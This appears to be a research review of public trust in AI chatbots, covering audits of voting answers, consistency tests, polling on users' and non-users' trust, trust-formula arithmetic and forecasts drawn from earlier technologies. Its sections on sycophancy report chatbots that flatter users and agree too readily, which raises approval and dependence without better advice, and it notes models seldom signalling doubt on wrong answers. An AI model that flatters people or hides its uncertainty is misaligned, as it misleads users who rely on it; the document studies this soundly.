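### One voting answer in seven

Questions about how to vote are a good test because they usually have a definite answer, and a wrong answer can make someone lose their vote. In the test Gardner describes, researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. Of the October answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

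Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three of its answers about voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product gave about the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged roughly 7%. The 13.9% figure doesn't account for how many voters use each product, and a voter's risk depends on which one they use.

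NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) included the companies' replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Spanish speakers got less help with the same voting questions. In Spanish, 32% of questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

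An accurate answer can also be incomplete. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, which covers two rounds of tests, found that technical accuracy had improved but the AI often failed to direct voters to official sources, where they could quickly confirm details such as a registration deadline.

### Right once, or right every time?

A chatbot that is accurate on average may still give a person the wrong answer to their question. It may answer the same question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow, or get it wrong when a detail changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

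The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and the models couldn't search the web. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had dropped questions that many people failed. Nobody asked the raters for 16 answers in a row, so there is no human score for consistency.

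Asking a strong model the same question again is a poor way to check its answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right on all four tries 97.5% of the time, so when it was wrong, it was usually wrong every time. Changing a detail in the question may reveal more, because when one of the top 12 models failed on any of a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one.

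People's own sense of what is difficult can also mislead them. Across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models. Someone who photographs a tray of tablets and asks a chatbot how many are left may trust the answer because counting is easy for people, even though the chatbot might be more reliable on a question about tax rules.

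Wrong answers seldom come with a clear warning. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of them. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. This helps explain why the participants in Steyvers's experiments, described earlier, had such trouble picking out the mistakes.

### Trust and accuracy by subject

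Trust and accuracy are hard to compare because polls measure the share of people who trust chatbots, while audits measure the share of answers that are accurate. If 20% of the public trusts chatbots for news and 80% of chatbots' news answers have no major error, the 60-point difference doesn't measure how much too wary the public is. Everyone could believe that chatbots are right 80% of the time and still disagree about whether that is good enough to trust them. At best, the comparison shows whether people trust chatbots too much or too little.

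| Subject | Stated trust or use | Measured performance | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard diagnosis from a full record | 15% of Americans trusted AI at least as much as a professional to diagnose (2024) | 83% right | Generalists 36%; no specialists tested |
| One's own symptoms | 18% of users call chatbots' health information highly accurate | Under 34.5% named a relevant condition, with old models | People using their normal sources did no worse |
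| News | 20% of the public trust it; 72% of users trust their answers | 20% with major accuracy errors (2025) | None with journalists |
| Voting rules | 21% used or planned to use AI on candidates or ballot issues | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | None with election officials |
| Therapy | 5% of Britons trust AI more than a doctor | Clinicians rated written advice about as highly as an expert's | None on whether patients recover |

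The public seems most clearly too wary of AI when it is used as a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis. In the King's College London survey, only 7% of Britons said they would follow an AI over their doctor if evidence showed that the AI was more accurate in such cases. Given that premise, following the AI was the best option on accuracy alone. People may still have good reasons to want a doctor in charge, such as having someone to hold responsible. The American figure of 15% is weaker evidence of excessive caution, because it dates from 2024 and the AI of that time may not have deserved more trust.

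Users seem too trusting about details and sources. Most people who use AI for news trust its answers and few check them, yet nearly a third of the answers in the EBU audit had serious sourcing problems. Voting rules are so easy to check on an official website that relying on a chatbot alone is hard to justify, even if it is right nine times out of ten. For symptoms, whether trust is deserved depends on what the person does next. A chatbot's answer can do good if it prompts a visit to the doctor, even when the diagnosis is wrong, but it can do serious harm if it leads someone to skip a visit they needed.

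Better-informed users would still misjudge some chatbots if they trusted them all equally, because the quality of answers differs between products. Someone who moderately trusted "chatbots" on voting rules in October 2026 would have trusted Claude too much and some of its rivals too little. Surveys that ask about chatbots as a single category can't detect either mistake.

No fair comparison exists between chatbots and human experts on news. The EBU's assessors were journalists whose employers compete with chatbots for readers, and they did not mark their colleagues' work by the same rules. A fair test would give reporters and chatbots the same questions and deadline, then have outsiders mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The reporters would make mistakes too, and until someone counts those mistakes, nobody can tell whether a reader who switches to a chatbot ends up better or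 worse informed.

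## Who trusts chatbots more, and what changes their minds?

Whether someone already uses a chatbot is the best predictor of whether they trust chatbots. Age, education and politics matter much less, and lawsuits and publicised mistakes have had no clear effect on poll results. Growth in the number of users probably explains more of the change since 2022 than anything else, although researchers can't yet say how much of users' trust comes from using chatbots and how much they had before.

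### The user gap

People who use chatbots trust them more than people who don't. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 69% of users and 18% of non-users trusted them on physical health, a gap of 51 points. The gap was 46 points for mental health (62% against 16%). In the Reuters Institute's survey, it was 27 points for news (44% against 17%).

Using a chatbot may build trust, because most of its answers turn out to be fine. But people who already trust chatbots may also be more likely to start using them. Suppose two sisters get migraines. One has always liked new technology and readily asks ChatGPT about hers. The other distrusts it, but tries it one night when the surgery is closed and finds its answer sensible. A pollster who interviewed them afterwards would record two users who trust chatbots, even though using one changed only the second sister's mind.

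KFF's figures also show that people who trusted AI were more likely to have used it. About 20% of adults had used AI for physical health and trusted it, 9% had used it without trusting it, 13% trusted it without having used it, and 58% had neither used nor trusted it. So 61% of the people who trusted AI on health had used it for that purpose, compared with 13% of those who didn't trust it. By the same calculation, 22% of the people who trusted AI for news had used it for news, compared with 7% of those who didn't. Most people who trust chatbots for news therefore don't get news from them, perhaps because they are happy with what they already read.

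### Does using a chatbot build trust?

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to follow the same people over time, and preferably decide at random who uses a chatbot. Several studies have followed the same people over time, but none of them compared chatbot users with people who didn't use one.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The students answered before they used it in class, at the end of their first class with it, and after a ten-day project. About half had never used it before. Average trust rose at each stage, but using Copilot wasn't the only possible cause. In the first class, the students worked with it themselves for only 13 minutes. For much of the rest, an instructor explained and demonstrated the technology,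 which may also have raised their trust.

In *Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They rated it as more competent and useful with each session, and became more willing to take its advice. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat, so they weren't simply rating everything higher over time.

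After five days, participants in the same study were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, comfort with asking people had fallen during the week. It held steady in the third group, whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire about their lives. The researchers suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine and so was harder to treat as a substitute for a person. If the result holds up, using chatbots could narrow the gap with human experts by making people more comfortable with chatbots and less comfortable with experts, though advice about a quarrel with a friend is very different from a diagnosis.

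A longer trial found no such rise. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Participants' ratings of its helpfulness did not rise over the month, and fell slightly among those who discussed emotional subjects. Trust may rise in the first few days and then level off, but this is a guess because the two studies used different chatbots and asked different questions.

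The other longitudinal evidence is weak. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in AI at 3.57 before using a chatbot and their trust in that chatbot at 3.85 afterwards. The first question was about AI in general, and people usually think better of the particular chatbot they used. Even if the two questions were comparable, the gain would be about half a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers), whereas KFF's user gap on physical health would be about 1.4 standard deviations if trust follows a bell curve. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed between 21 and 36 people at a German institute in each of three rounds. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, but the group was too small and too favorable to AI to generalize much from.

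So experience probably builds some trust, but no effect in these studies is large enough to explain the whole gap between users and non-users. Much of it must come from who chooses to use chatbots. A trial could settle this by giving a random half of a group of non-users a chatbot and some help using it, then asking everyone the same trust question six months later.

How often people use chatbots predicts their trust less well than whether they use them for a particular purpose. In the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, frequent users trusted chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.33. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, found a link of similar strength after allowing for age, education and several other traits. In both studies, frequency of use accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in trust, so many heavy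 users evidently have doubts and some people who seldom use a chatbot think well of it.

### How more users can raise average trust

The composition effect described earlier, in which average trust rises because more people have become users, follows from a simple formula:

T = u × a + (1 − u) × b

The share of the public that trusts chatbots depends on how many people use them and on how many users and non-users trust them. In KFF's poll on physical health, 29% of people used chatbots. Of those users, 69% trusted them, compared with 18% of non-users. Overall trust is therefore about 33% (0.29 × 0.69 + 0.71 × 0.18). Health Populi gives KFF's published total as one-third. The same calculation also works for the other two subjects.

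| Subject | Users | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Calculated total | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health, US | 29% | 69% | 18% | 33% | One-third |
| Mental health, US | 16% | 62% | 16% | 23% | 23% |
| News, 48 markets | 10% | 44% | 17% | 20% | 20% |

When T changes between two polls, the change splits exactly into two parts:

- **More users:** the change in u, multiplied by the average user gap (a − b) over the two polls.
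- **Changed views within the groups:** the change in a multiplied by the average share of users, plus the change in b multiplied by the average share of non-users.

Suppose the share of people who use chatbots doubles from 20% to 40%, while trust falls from 70% to 65% among users and from 20% to 15% among non-users. Average trust still rises from 30% to 35%, because the growth in users adds ten points and the lower trust within each group subtracts five. A newspaper could truthfully report that trust in chatbots had risen, although both groups had become more sceptical.

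KFF's data don't allow an exact split of the change since 2024, because the earlier poll counted anyone who had used AI for anything as a user. The 2024 results from Presiado and colleagues, 29% among all adults and 36% among the 64% who counted as users, imply about 17% among people who had never used AI, a gap of only 19 points between users and non-users. The gap has probably not grown from 19 points to 51, because the 2024 users included many people who had used AI for things like recipes but never for health questions.

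We can still roughly estimate how much the growth in users raised trust if we count people who used AI for health at least monthly as the users in 2024. KFF put them at 17% of adults. If users and non-users had each been as trusting then as in 2026, average trust would have been 27%, and the growth in users alone would have raised it by six points. The published totals rose by about four, so the growth in users is enough to explain the whole rise, with no sign that either group became more trusting. But a four-point rise is close to what chance could produce, and monthly users aren't quite the same people as those who used AI in the past year.

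Some individuals may still have changed their minds. If only people who already trusted AI started using it, the public's average trust wouldn't move. In KFF's March poll, 13% of adults trusted AI on health without having used it. If all of them tried it tomorrow, the share of users would rise to 42%, trust among users would rise to 78%, and trust among non-users would fall to zero, while trust among all adults stayed at 33%. The gap in trust between users and non-users would grow by 27 points without anyone changing their mind. A growing share of users can raise the public's average only if some of the new users became more trusting, either when they tried a chatbot or shortly before.

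The actual rise was four points. The expected rise was zero if new users had all trusted chatbots already, and six points if they had started out like other non-users. The four-point figure is too uncertain to favour either explanation.

Trust in AI as a whole fell seven points in the Melbourne study while chatbot use was spreading quickly. If using AI builds trust, the new users should have pushed the average up, so trust among everyone else must have fallen by more than seven points.

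### Age, education and money

All the evidence on personal traits is correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign traits such as age or income. Much of it is also about chatbot use rather than trust.

Younger people use chatbots more. KFF found that 28% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had used AI for their mental health in the past year, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest group used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 5% of the oldest. The differences in trust seem smaller. In 2024, Presiado and colleagues found that adults under 50 were somewhat more confident than older adults that chatbots' health information was accurate, but about half or more of every age group were not confident.

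Age still matters a little among AI users. In the same 2024 poll, 54% of users under 50 thought they could tell true from false in a chatbot's answers, compared with 41% of older users. But this measures users' confidence in their own judgment, and the youngest adults aren't all keen on AI. Young Britons were more opposed than older Britons to using AI in clinical decisions.

Education and income make little difference to who asks AI about health. In KFF's May 2026 poll, about three in ten people in every education and income group did so at least monthly. Graduates and people with household incomes of $90,000 or more were more confident that they could spot false answers. Li and Aral found in their search experiment that graduates trusted AI answers more.

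The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI trust it more. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found that university students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less. In the Chinese survey, by contrast, people who rated their own AI literacy highly were much more trusting, and trust was linked more strongly to self-rated literacy than to use. Some of the programming students in Shah and colleagues' study also said that learning the basics of how AI processes language had raised their trust.

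These studies probably measured different kinds of knowledge. Someone can be good at getting a chatbot to write a letter, and rate themselves as AI-literate, without knowing that it composes text from statistical patterns and can invent a reference, so self-ratings can't show which kind of knowledge a person has. People who are confident using a chatbot may trust it more, while knowing how it fails may reduce trust.

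People who have trouble getting medical care have a reason to use AI even if they don't trust it. Among people with household incomes below $40,000 who had used AI for health, 32% told KFF that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason. Uninsured people make greater use of AI for mental health, as noted earlier, but not for physical health. KFF also points out that younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured, which makes it hard to separate the effects of age, ethnicity and insurance. Lack of access explains some of the use, but the published results don't show whether it affects trust, because they don't compare trust between insured and uninsured people.

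The subject of a question matters more than any of these traits. Presiado and colleagues asked the same adults about several kinds of information in 2024, and 54% trusted chatbots on practical tasks such as cooking, 48% on technology, 29% on health and 19% on politics. A person could reasonably accept a chatbot's advice on descaling a kettle, where a mistake shows up quickly and does little harm, but doubt what it says about a candidate's record.

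Bouyzourn and Birch found similar variation among students, who trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and least for entertainment and for producing citations. Confidence in its references was still the best single predictor of a student's overall trust in it, even though ChatGPT was known to get references wrong.

### Do people who distrust institutions trust chatbots more?

Someone who has lost faith in health agencies or newspapers might turn to a chatbot because it seems impartial. But some people are more trusting in general, so those who trust institutions might also trust chatbots more.

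The American evidence for the first idea is thin. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people who were more sceptical of medicine had a slightly better opinion of an invented AI nurse but not of ChatGPT. Democrats and Republicans differ little in their confidence in chatbots for news. Republicans were somewhat more trusting in Li and Aral's 2024 experiment. Distrust of the usual sources could explain that, but the experiment's nine topics or unusually well-educated sample could explain it just as easily.

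Some people may have turned to chatbots because they lost faith in institutions, but too few did to change the national figures much. When trust in the CDC fell sharply, trust in AI on health rose by only about four points, and the growth in users can account for that rise.

Evidence from China supports the second idea. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a domestic and a foreign AI product. It measured two kinds of trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and in ChatGPT: belief that the chatbot is competent and reliable, and emotional trust, which includes willingness to share one's feelings with it. The table shows average scores out of five for people whose trust in government was one standard deviation below or above the average.

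| Kind of trust | DeepSeek, low trust in government | ChatGPT, low trust in government | DeepSeek, high trust in government | ChatGPT, high trust in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Emotional | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People who trusted the government more also trusted DeepSeek more, and trusted it over ChatGPT by a wider margin. Huang and colleagues explain this as people extending their trust in the state to a product it regulates. But the same people also rated ChatGPT higher than others did, even though it is American and hard to reach from China. National loyalty can't easily explain that, so part of the pattern is probably that some people are more trusting in general.

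The link also comes partly from the survey's questions, which measured trust in government with statements about AI policy, such as whether officials in charge of AI are trustworthy. People who like AI would tend to agree with those statements. The participants were mostly young volunteers, many of them students, and people who make the effort to use ChatGPT in China are unusual. The results show that trust in government and trust in chatbots can go together, but not that one causes the other.

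### Why does trust vary so much between countries?

People in emerging economies generally trust AI more than people in rich ones, as the Melbourne study's figures on big technology companies suggest. The gap in trust between users and non-users may explain part of this, because average trust should be higher in countries where more people use chatbots, but it can't explain much of the difference for news. If users and non-users in every country matched the worldwide averages for their groups, 18% of people would trust chatbots for news in a country where 4% used them for it, and 21% would where 14% did. In Britain, where 4% use them, only 6% trust them, so British non-users must be far less trusting than non-users elsewhere.

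Sampling probably makes the contrast between rich and poorer countries look larger than it is. These surveys are mostly online, and where many people have poor internet access, respondents tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the population. In poorer countries, a chatbot may also be a bigger improvement on what people had before. For someone who lives hours from a clinic, the alternative to asking ChatGPT about a child's fever may be asking a neighbour. This explanation is plausible, but no survey has tested it by comparing people with good and bad access to doctors in the same country.

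### What changes one person's mind?

People lose trust when they notice mistakes. The programming students said wrong suggestions were one of the main reasons they trusted the assistant less. After ten days they trusted it more than at the start, but they also stressed that a competent programmer has to check its work. Code is easy to check because a program that doesn't run reveals a mistake. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people generally stopped following a bad adviser only if somebody told them the right answers. Someone who has asked about a rash rarely gets that feedback.

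A warm manner has a larger effect on how much people like a chatbot than on how useful they think it is. Kirk and colleagues tested this by adjusting a language model's internal activity to make five versions that ranged from colder to friendlier but were otherwise as alike as possible. They randomly assigned participants to the versions, so the differences in this table can be attributed to the chatbot's manner. Each difference is the average for the friendlier versions minus the average for the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

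| Measure | Effect of a friendlier manner |
|---|---|
| Felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (chance could explain this) |

Reliance was self-reported and covered acting on the chatbot's advice, using its information, and wanting to discuss problems with it. Friendliness raised reliance slightly but didn't make people think the chatbot was more helpful. The topic of conversation had a larger effect. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to politics, even though they found the conversations less helpful.

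The friendlier versions' advantage also shrank over time. They scored 11 points higher for being engaging in the first session, but only four points higher by the twentieth. Moderately friendly versions did better than very friendly ones throughout. A company that tests a new personality only briefly could easily overestimate how much people will like it after a month.

Friendliness can still lead people to accept more wrong answers, as it did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Their warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, but gave the same facts as the neutral one. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, so most people may already see an ordinary chatbot as fairly friendly.

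### Does flattery work?

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality than a non-sycophantic one's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The results were the same whether participants read a conversation or had one themselves.

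People also tend to prefer a flattering chatbot when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

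These people seem to have wanted to talk to the flattering chatbot without believing it gave better advice. A high approval rating for such a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that people think it is accurate.

Extra flattery may do little to improve how people rate chatbots that are already polite. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a bluntly objective chatbot lower for respect than an ordinary one. But their ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust didn't clearly differ between the ordinary chatbot and two flattering versions.

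Warnings can lower people's opinion of a flattering chatbot without stopping it from making them surer that they are right. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not its effect on how far they thought they were in the right in a personal conflict or whether they meant to apologise.

### Have failures and lawsuits left a mark?

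No published poll seems to have measured trust in chatbots just before and after a widely reported failure or lawsuit. Kirk and colleagues note that by late 2025 the deaths of young users had led to lawsuits and urgent changes to safeguards. Pew's measure of concern about AI barely moved between June 2025 and June 2026.

Yearly polls would miss a fall in trust that lasted a few weeks, and Pew's question doesn't measure whether people believe chatbots' answers. The many alarming news stories about AI may also have added to the rise in concern in the first half of 2023, but the polls don't separate their effect from that of the technology itself.

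Only about a third of the people Gallup surveyed who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy. The AP suggests that experts' warnings about false answers have reached even frequent users. That could be true, but users could also have found the mistakes themselves. Without an earlier poll on the same question, it is impossible to tell whether they ever trusted AI more.

### What explains the change since 2022?

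A trait can explain large differences in trust between people but almost none of the change in trust over time. Suppose people under 50 were 20 points more trusting than everyone else, and their share of the population changed by one percentage point in four years. Average trust would move by only 0.2 points. The population's mix of education, income and nationality changes almost as slowly, but the share of people who use chatbots has grown from almost nothing.

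The table ranks the factors by how well they explain the change in trust in chatbots since 2022. The order below the first row is a judgement, because no study has compared all the factors.

| Factor | Differences between people | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| More people using chatbots | Very large, partly because trusting people become users | Enough to explain the small rise in Americans' trust on health |
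| Experience and better answers | Moderate | Plausible, but of unknown size |
| Warmer chatbots | Small | Probably a little more reliance |
| Distrust of institutions | Unclear; the opposite pattern in China | Narrowed the gap with health agencies, with little sign of raising trust in AI |
| Flattery | Raises approval compared with bluntness | Little, if chatbots haven't become more flattering |
| Age, education, income and country | Small to large | Almost none |
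| Failures and lawsuits | Not measured | No visible effect |

Better answers rank fairly high among the reasons people come to trust chatbots more, because chatbots have improved so quickly. Yazan and colleagues had planned to test people with questions that chatbots were known to get wrong, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write harder ones. But people often miss errors, which limits how much an improvement in accuracy can raise their trust.

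Warmth ranks above flattery because there is better evidence that it has increased. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-building behaviour towards users, and found that scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in the models it compared. The effect of warmth is still likely to be modest, since the full difference between the friendlier and colder versions in the British trial changed reliance by less than three points out of 100.

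## Where is trust in chatbots heading?

Use of chatbots for advice will probably keep growing over the next few years, and stated trust in them will probably grow more slowly. Experience with online health information suggests that trust in doctors needn't fall as a result. Hardly anyone has published a forecast on the subject, so these predictions rest mostly on arithmetic and on what happened with earlier technologies.

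### Trust, use and reliance need separate forecasts

A man who has asked a chatbot about his bad knee for three years might think less of it than he did at first because he has caught it making mistakes. He might still use it more often, because it is on his phone, and check its answers less, because nothing has gone wrong so far. His stated trust would have fallen while his use and reliance rose, so whether the prediction "trust in AI will grow" is right about him depends on which of these "trust" means.

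Use is the easiest of these to forecast because it has a clear upward trend, at least on health, despite widespread unease about AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans expected AI to hurt society and 59% distrusted companies to manage it responsibly.

Reliance is the hardest to forecast because there is little baseline data. In March 2026, KFF found that 16% of adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care, and that 13% had at some time entered personal medical information, such as test results, into an AI tool. Sharing test results is better evidence of reliance than stating an opinion, though both figures are self-reported. KFF's 2024 report has no matching figures, so these don't yet show a trend.

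### What if use doubled?

KFF's figures show that 29% of adults use AI for physical health, and that stated trust is 69% among users and 18% among non-users. If the share of users doubled to 58% and trust within each group stayed the same, average trust would rise from 33% to about 48% (0.58 × 69% + 0.42 × 18%).

That extra 15 points depends on the strong assumption that new users will trust AI on health as much as present users do. About half of the new users would have to start trusting it. The table shows what happens under other assumptions. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because the sizes of the changes are invented.

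| Scenario | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, with 29% using AI | 69% | 18% | 33% |
| Use doubles, each group's trust stays the same | 69% | 18% | 48% |
| Use doubles, but only 45% of new users trust AI | 57% | 18% | 41% |
| Use doubles, and a scandal takes 15 points off users' trust | 54% | 18% | 39% |
| Use doubles, with both warier new users and a scandal | 42% | 18% | 32% |
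| Use doubles, and better answers add 10 points among users and 5 among non-users | 79% | 23% | 55% |
| Use doubles, everyone who already trusts AI starts using it, and nobody changes their mind | 57% | 0% | 33% |

A scandal would have to cut trust among users from 69% to about 44% to cancel out the growth in use and return the average to its present level. A smaller scandal could have the same result if new users were also warier, as the fifth row shows. No failure so far has visibly affected the polls.

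The most optimistic scenario depends on people noticing that answers have improved. People are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so trust may lag well behind accuracy. Several companies have launched health products that let people connect their medical records, according to KFF, and these might make trust rise faster. AI is best at diagnosis when it has the whole record, and an answer that mentions a patient's own cholesterol reading may also seem more convincing, whether or not it is right.

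The most reasonable guess seems to be an average of around 40% when use has doubled. The people who haven't yet tried AI for health have had four years to do so, and many probably have reasons not to. The same calculation also gave a slightly larger rise since 2024 than actually occurred, although that could be due to chance.

When use might double is also uncertain. KFF found that the share of adults using AI for health at least monthly grew by 12 percentage points in the 23 months to May 2026. If yearly use grows at the same pace in percentage points, it will double to 58% in late 2030. If it grows by the same proportion instead, it will reach 58% in the second half of 2028. Growth could also stall first, since 58% is a high share for any source of health information. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health in the past year and 80% had asked a professional.

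### What happened with the internet, search engines and Wikipedia?

The closest precedent is online health information, which also gave people a quick and private alternative to asking a doctor. The US National Cancer Institute has tracked trust in both doctors and online health information since the early 2000s. The table gives its results from *HINTS Brief 16*, along with two other series on earlier technologies.

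| What people were rating | Earlier | Later | Trust in human experts over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online health information (Americans with "a lot" of trust) | 23.4% in 2002 | 18.9% in 2008 | Doctors rose from 61.4% to 68.2% |
| Search engines for news (international) | 58% in 2013 | 59% in 2022 | Traditional media went from 58% to 57% |
| Online information in general (American internet users who find most or all of it reliable) | 58% around 1999 | 25% by 2020 | No matching question |

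By 2008, 55% of Americans who looked for cancer information went to the internet first, while 25% went to a health care provider first. Yet since 2002, trust in online health information had fallen and trust in doctors had risen. In 2010, Pew Research Center's *All Together Now* likewise concluded from its own surveys that the internet does not replace health professionals, even though people often turn to it first.

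Trust in doctors stayed high in later rounds of the cancer agency's survey. Asan, Yu and Crotty (2021), in *How clinician-patient communication affects trust in health information sources*, found that 95% of respondents had high trust in doctors in 2018, and *Variation in Trust in Cancer Information Sources* gives the same figure for 2022. These figures can't be compared with the 68% from 2008, because Asan and colleagues counted "some" trust as high trust. By that looser definition, 69% had high trust in the internet in 2018, but this doesn't mean that trust in it had more than tripled in a decade.

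The cancer agency suggests that trust in doctors may have risen because patients needed them to make sense of what they found online. If so, chatbots could affect trust differently, because they already do some of that explaining. In KFF's March poll, 19% of adults had used AI in the past year to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses. A web page about kidney disease may also have been written by a doctor, so people who trusted it were still partly trusting doctors. For now the precedent is holding, as Americans trusted their own doctors about as much in mid-2026 as in early 2025.

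The longest survey series is the least encouraging for chatbots. Cole's *Trust in online information* describes surveys that the University of Southern California began when just over 60% of Americans were online. As almost everyone else went online, the share of users who thought most or all online information was reliable fell by more than half. The share who believed little or none of it rose from 5% to 24%. Cole suggests the first decline may have come from a more varied public getting online, which is the "warier new users" scenario in the projection.

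But online information also changed as social media filled it with rumours, and a question about the whole internet covers unreliable sites as well as hospital websites. Chatbots have become more accurate since 2022, whereas the average web page probably hasn't improved much since 1999. A fall as steep as the one Cole describes therefore seems unlikely for chatbots, unless advertising or deliberate manipulation makes their answers worse.

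Trust in early search engines also dipped. Search Engine Land's *Center For The Digital Future* reports that 62% of American internet users thought most or all of the information from search engines was reliable in 2006, and 51% soon afterwards. The same 2,000 adults answered the university's survey each year, so newcomers are unlikely to explain much of the drop. Over the same period, trust in the websites of established media rose slightly, from 77% to 80%.

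Search engines took about 15 years from Google's launch in 1998 to become as trusted as the news media. The public relations firm Edelman asks people in many countries how much they trust different sources for general news and information. Search engines and the news media were tied at 58% in 2013, according to MarketingCharts' *Traditional Media Trusted More Than Owned Social Media for News Info*. The Drum's *Google leapfrogs old media as most trusted news source* (2015) reports that search moved ahead for the first time in 2015, by 64% to 62%, but only among a well-informed part of the public. In 2016, search had 63% and the news media 58%, according to Fortune (2016). By 2022 the lead had shrunk to two points, according to ASIS International's *People Distrust by Default, Study Finds*.

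On Edelman's measure, search engines became as trusted as the news media without trust in the news media collapsing. Other surveys do show trust in news falling. The internet may have contributed by taking newspapers' advertising, but that is different from readers deciding that Google is more truthful than journalists.

Wikipedia may have been accepted a little faster. It was 13 years old in 2014, when YouGov found that 64% of Britons trusted its authors at least "a fair amount" to tell the truth. About as many trusted BBC journalists (61%), and far fewer trusted journalists on "upmarket" newspapers (45%). But fewer people trusted the accuracy of Wikipedia (67%) than that of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* (83%), and only 7% trusted Wikipedia's accuracy "a great deal". A single poll can't show when Wikipedia reached that level of trust or whether trust in experts changed in the meantime.

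The most consistent pattern among the precedents is that use spread long before stated trust rose to match it, if it ever did. Chatbots have been popular for only four years. If they follow the same path as search engines, a 2030 survey could find that most people ask them about their health but fewer than half say they trust the answers.

### Has anyone published a forecast?

There appear to be no published forecasts, from expert panels or forecasting platforms, of how far people will trust chatbots for advice. The closest substitute is a survey question in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew asked people whether AI would ever reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. Among American adults, 63% said it never would and 13% said it would. About half of the AI experts surveyed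 thought it would.

This probably understates how much people will come to trust AI as a source of advice. Letting a machine decide whether you have an operation is a much bigger step than asking it about the risks. People may also be bad at predicting their own habits. In 1998, few would have said that they would look up a lump on their neck online before telling anyone about it. Experts may overestimate future trust, since people who build AI for a living are likely to think highly of it. Among the experts, 58% of men but only 30% of women expected to trust AI with such decisions.

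The Pew report also covers the effects people expect AI to have over the next 20 years. The public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect, compared with 84% of experts. Only 10% of the public and 18% of experts expected AI to improve the news people get, and just over half of each group expected it to make the news worse. These forecasts are about benefit rather than trust, but they suggest that trust in chatbots will grow more easily on health than on news.

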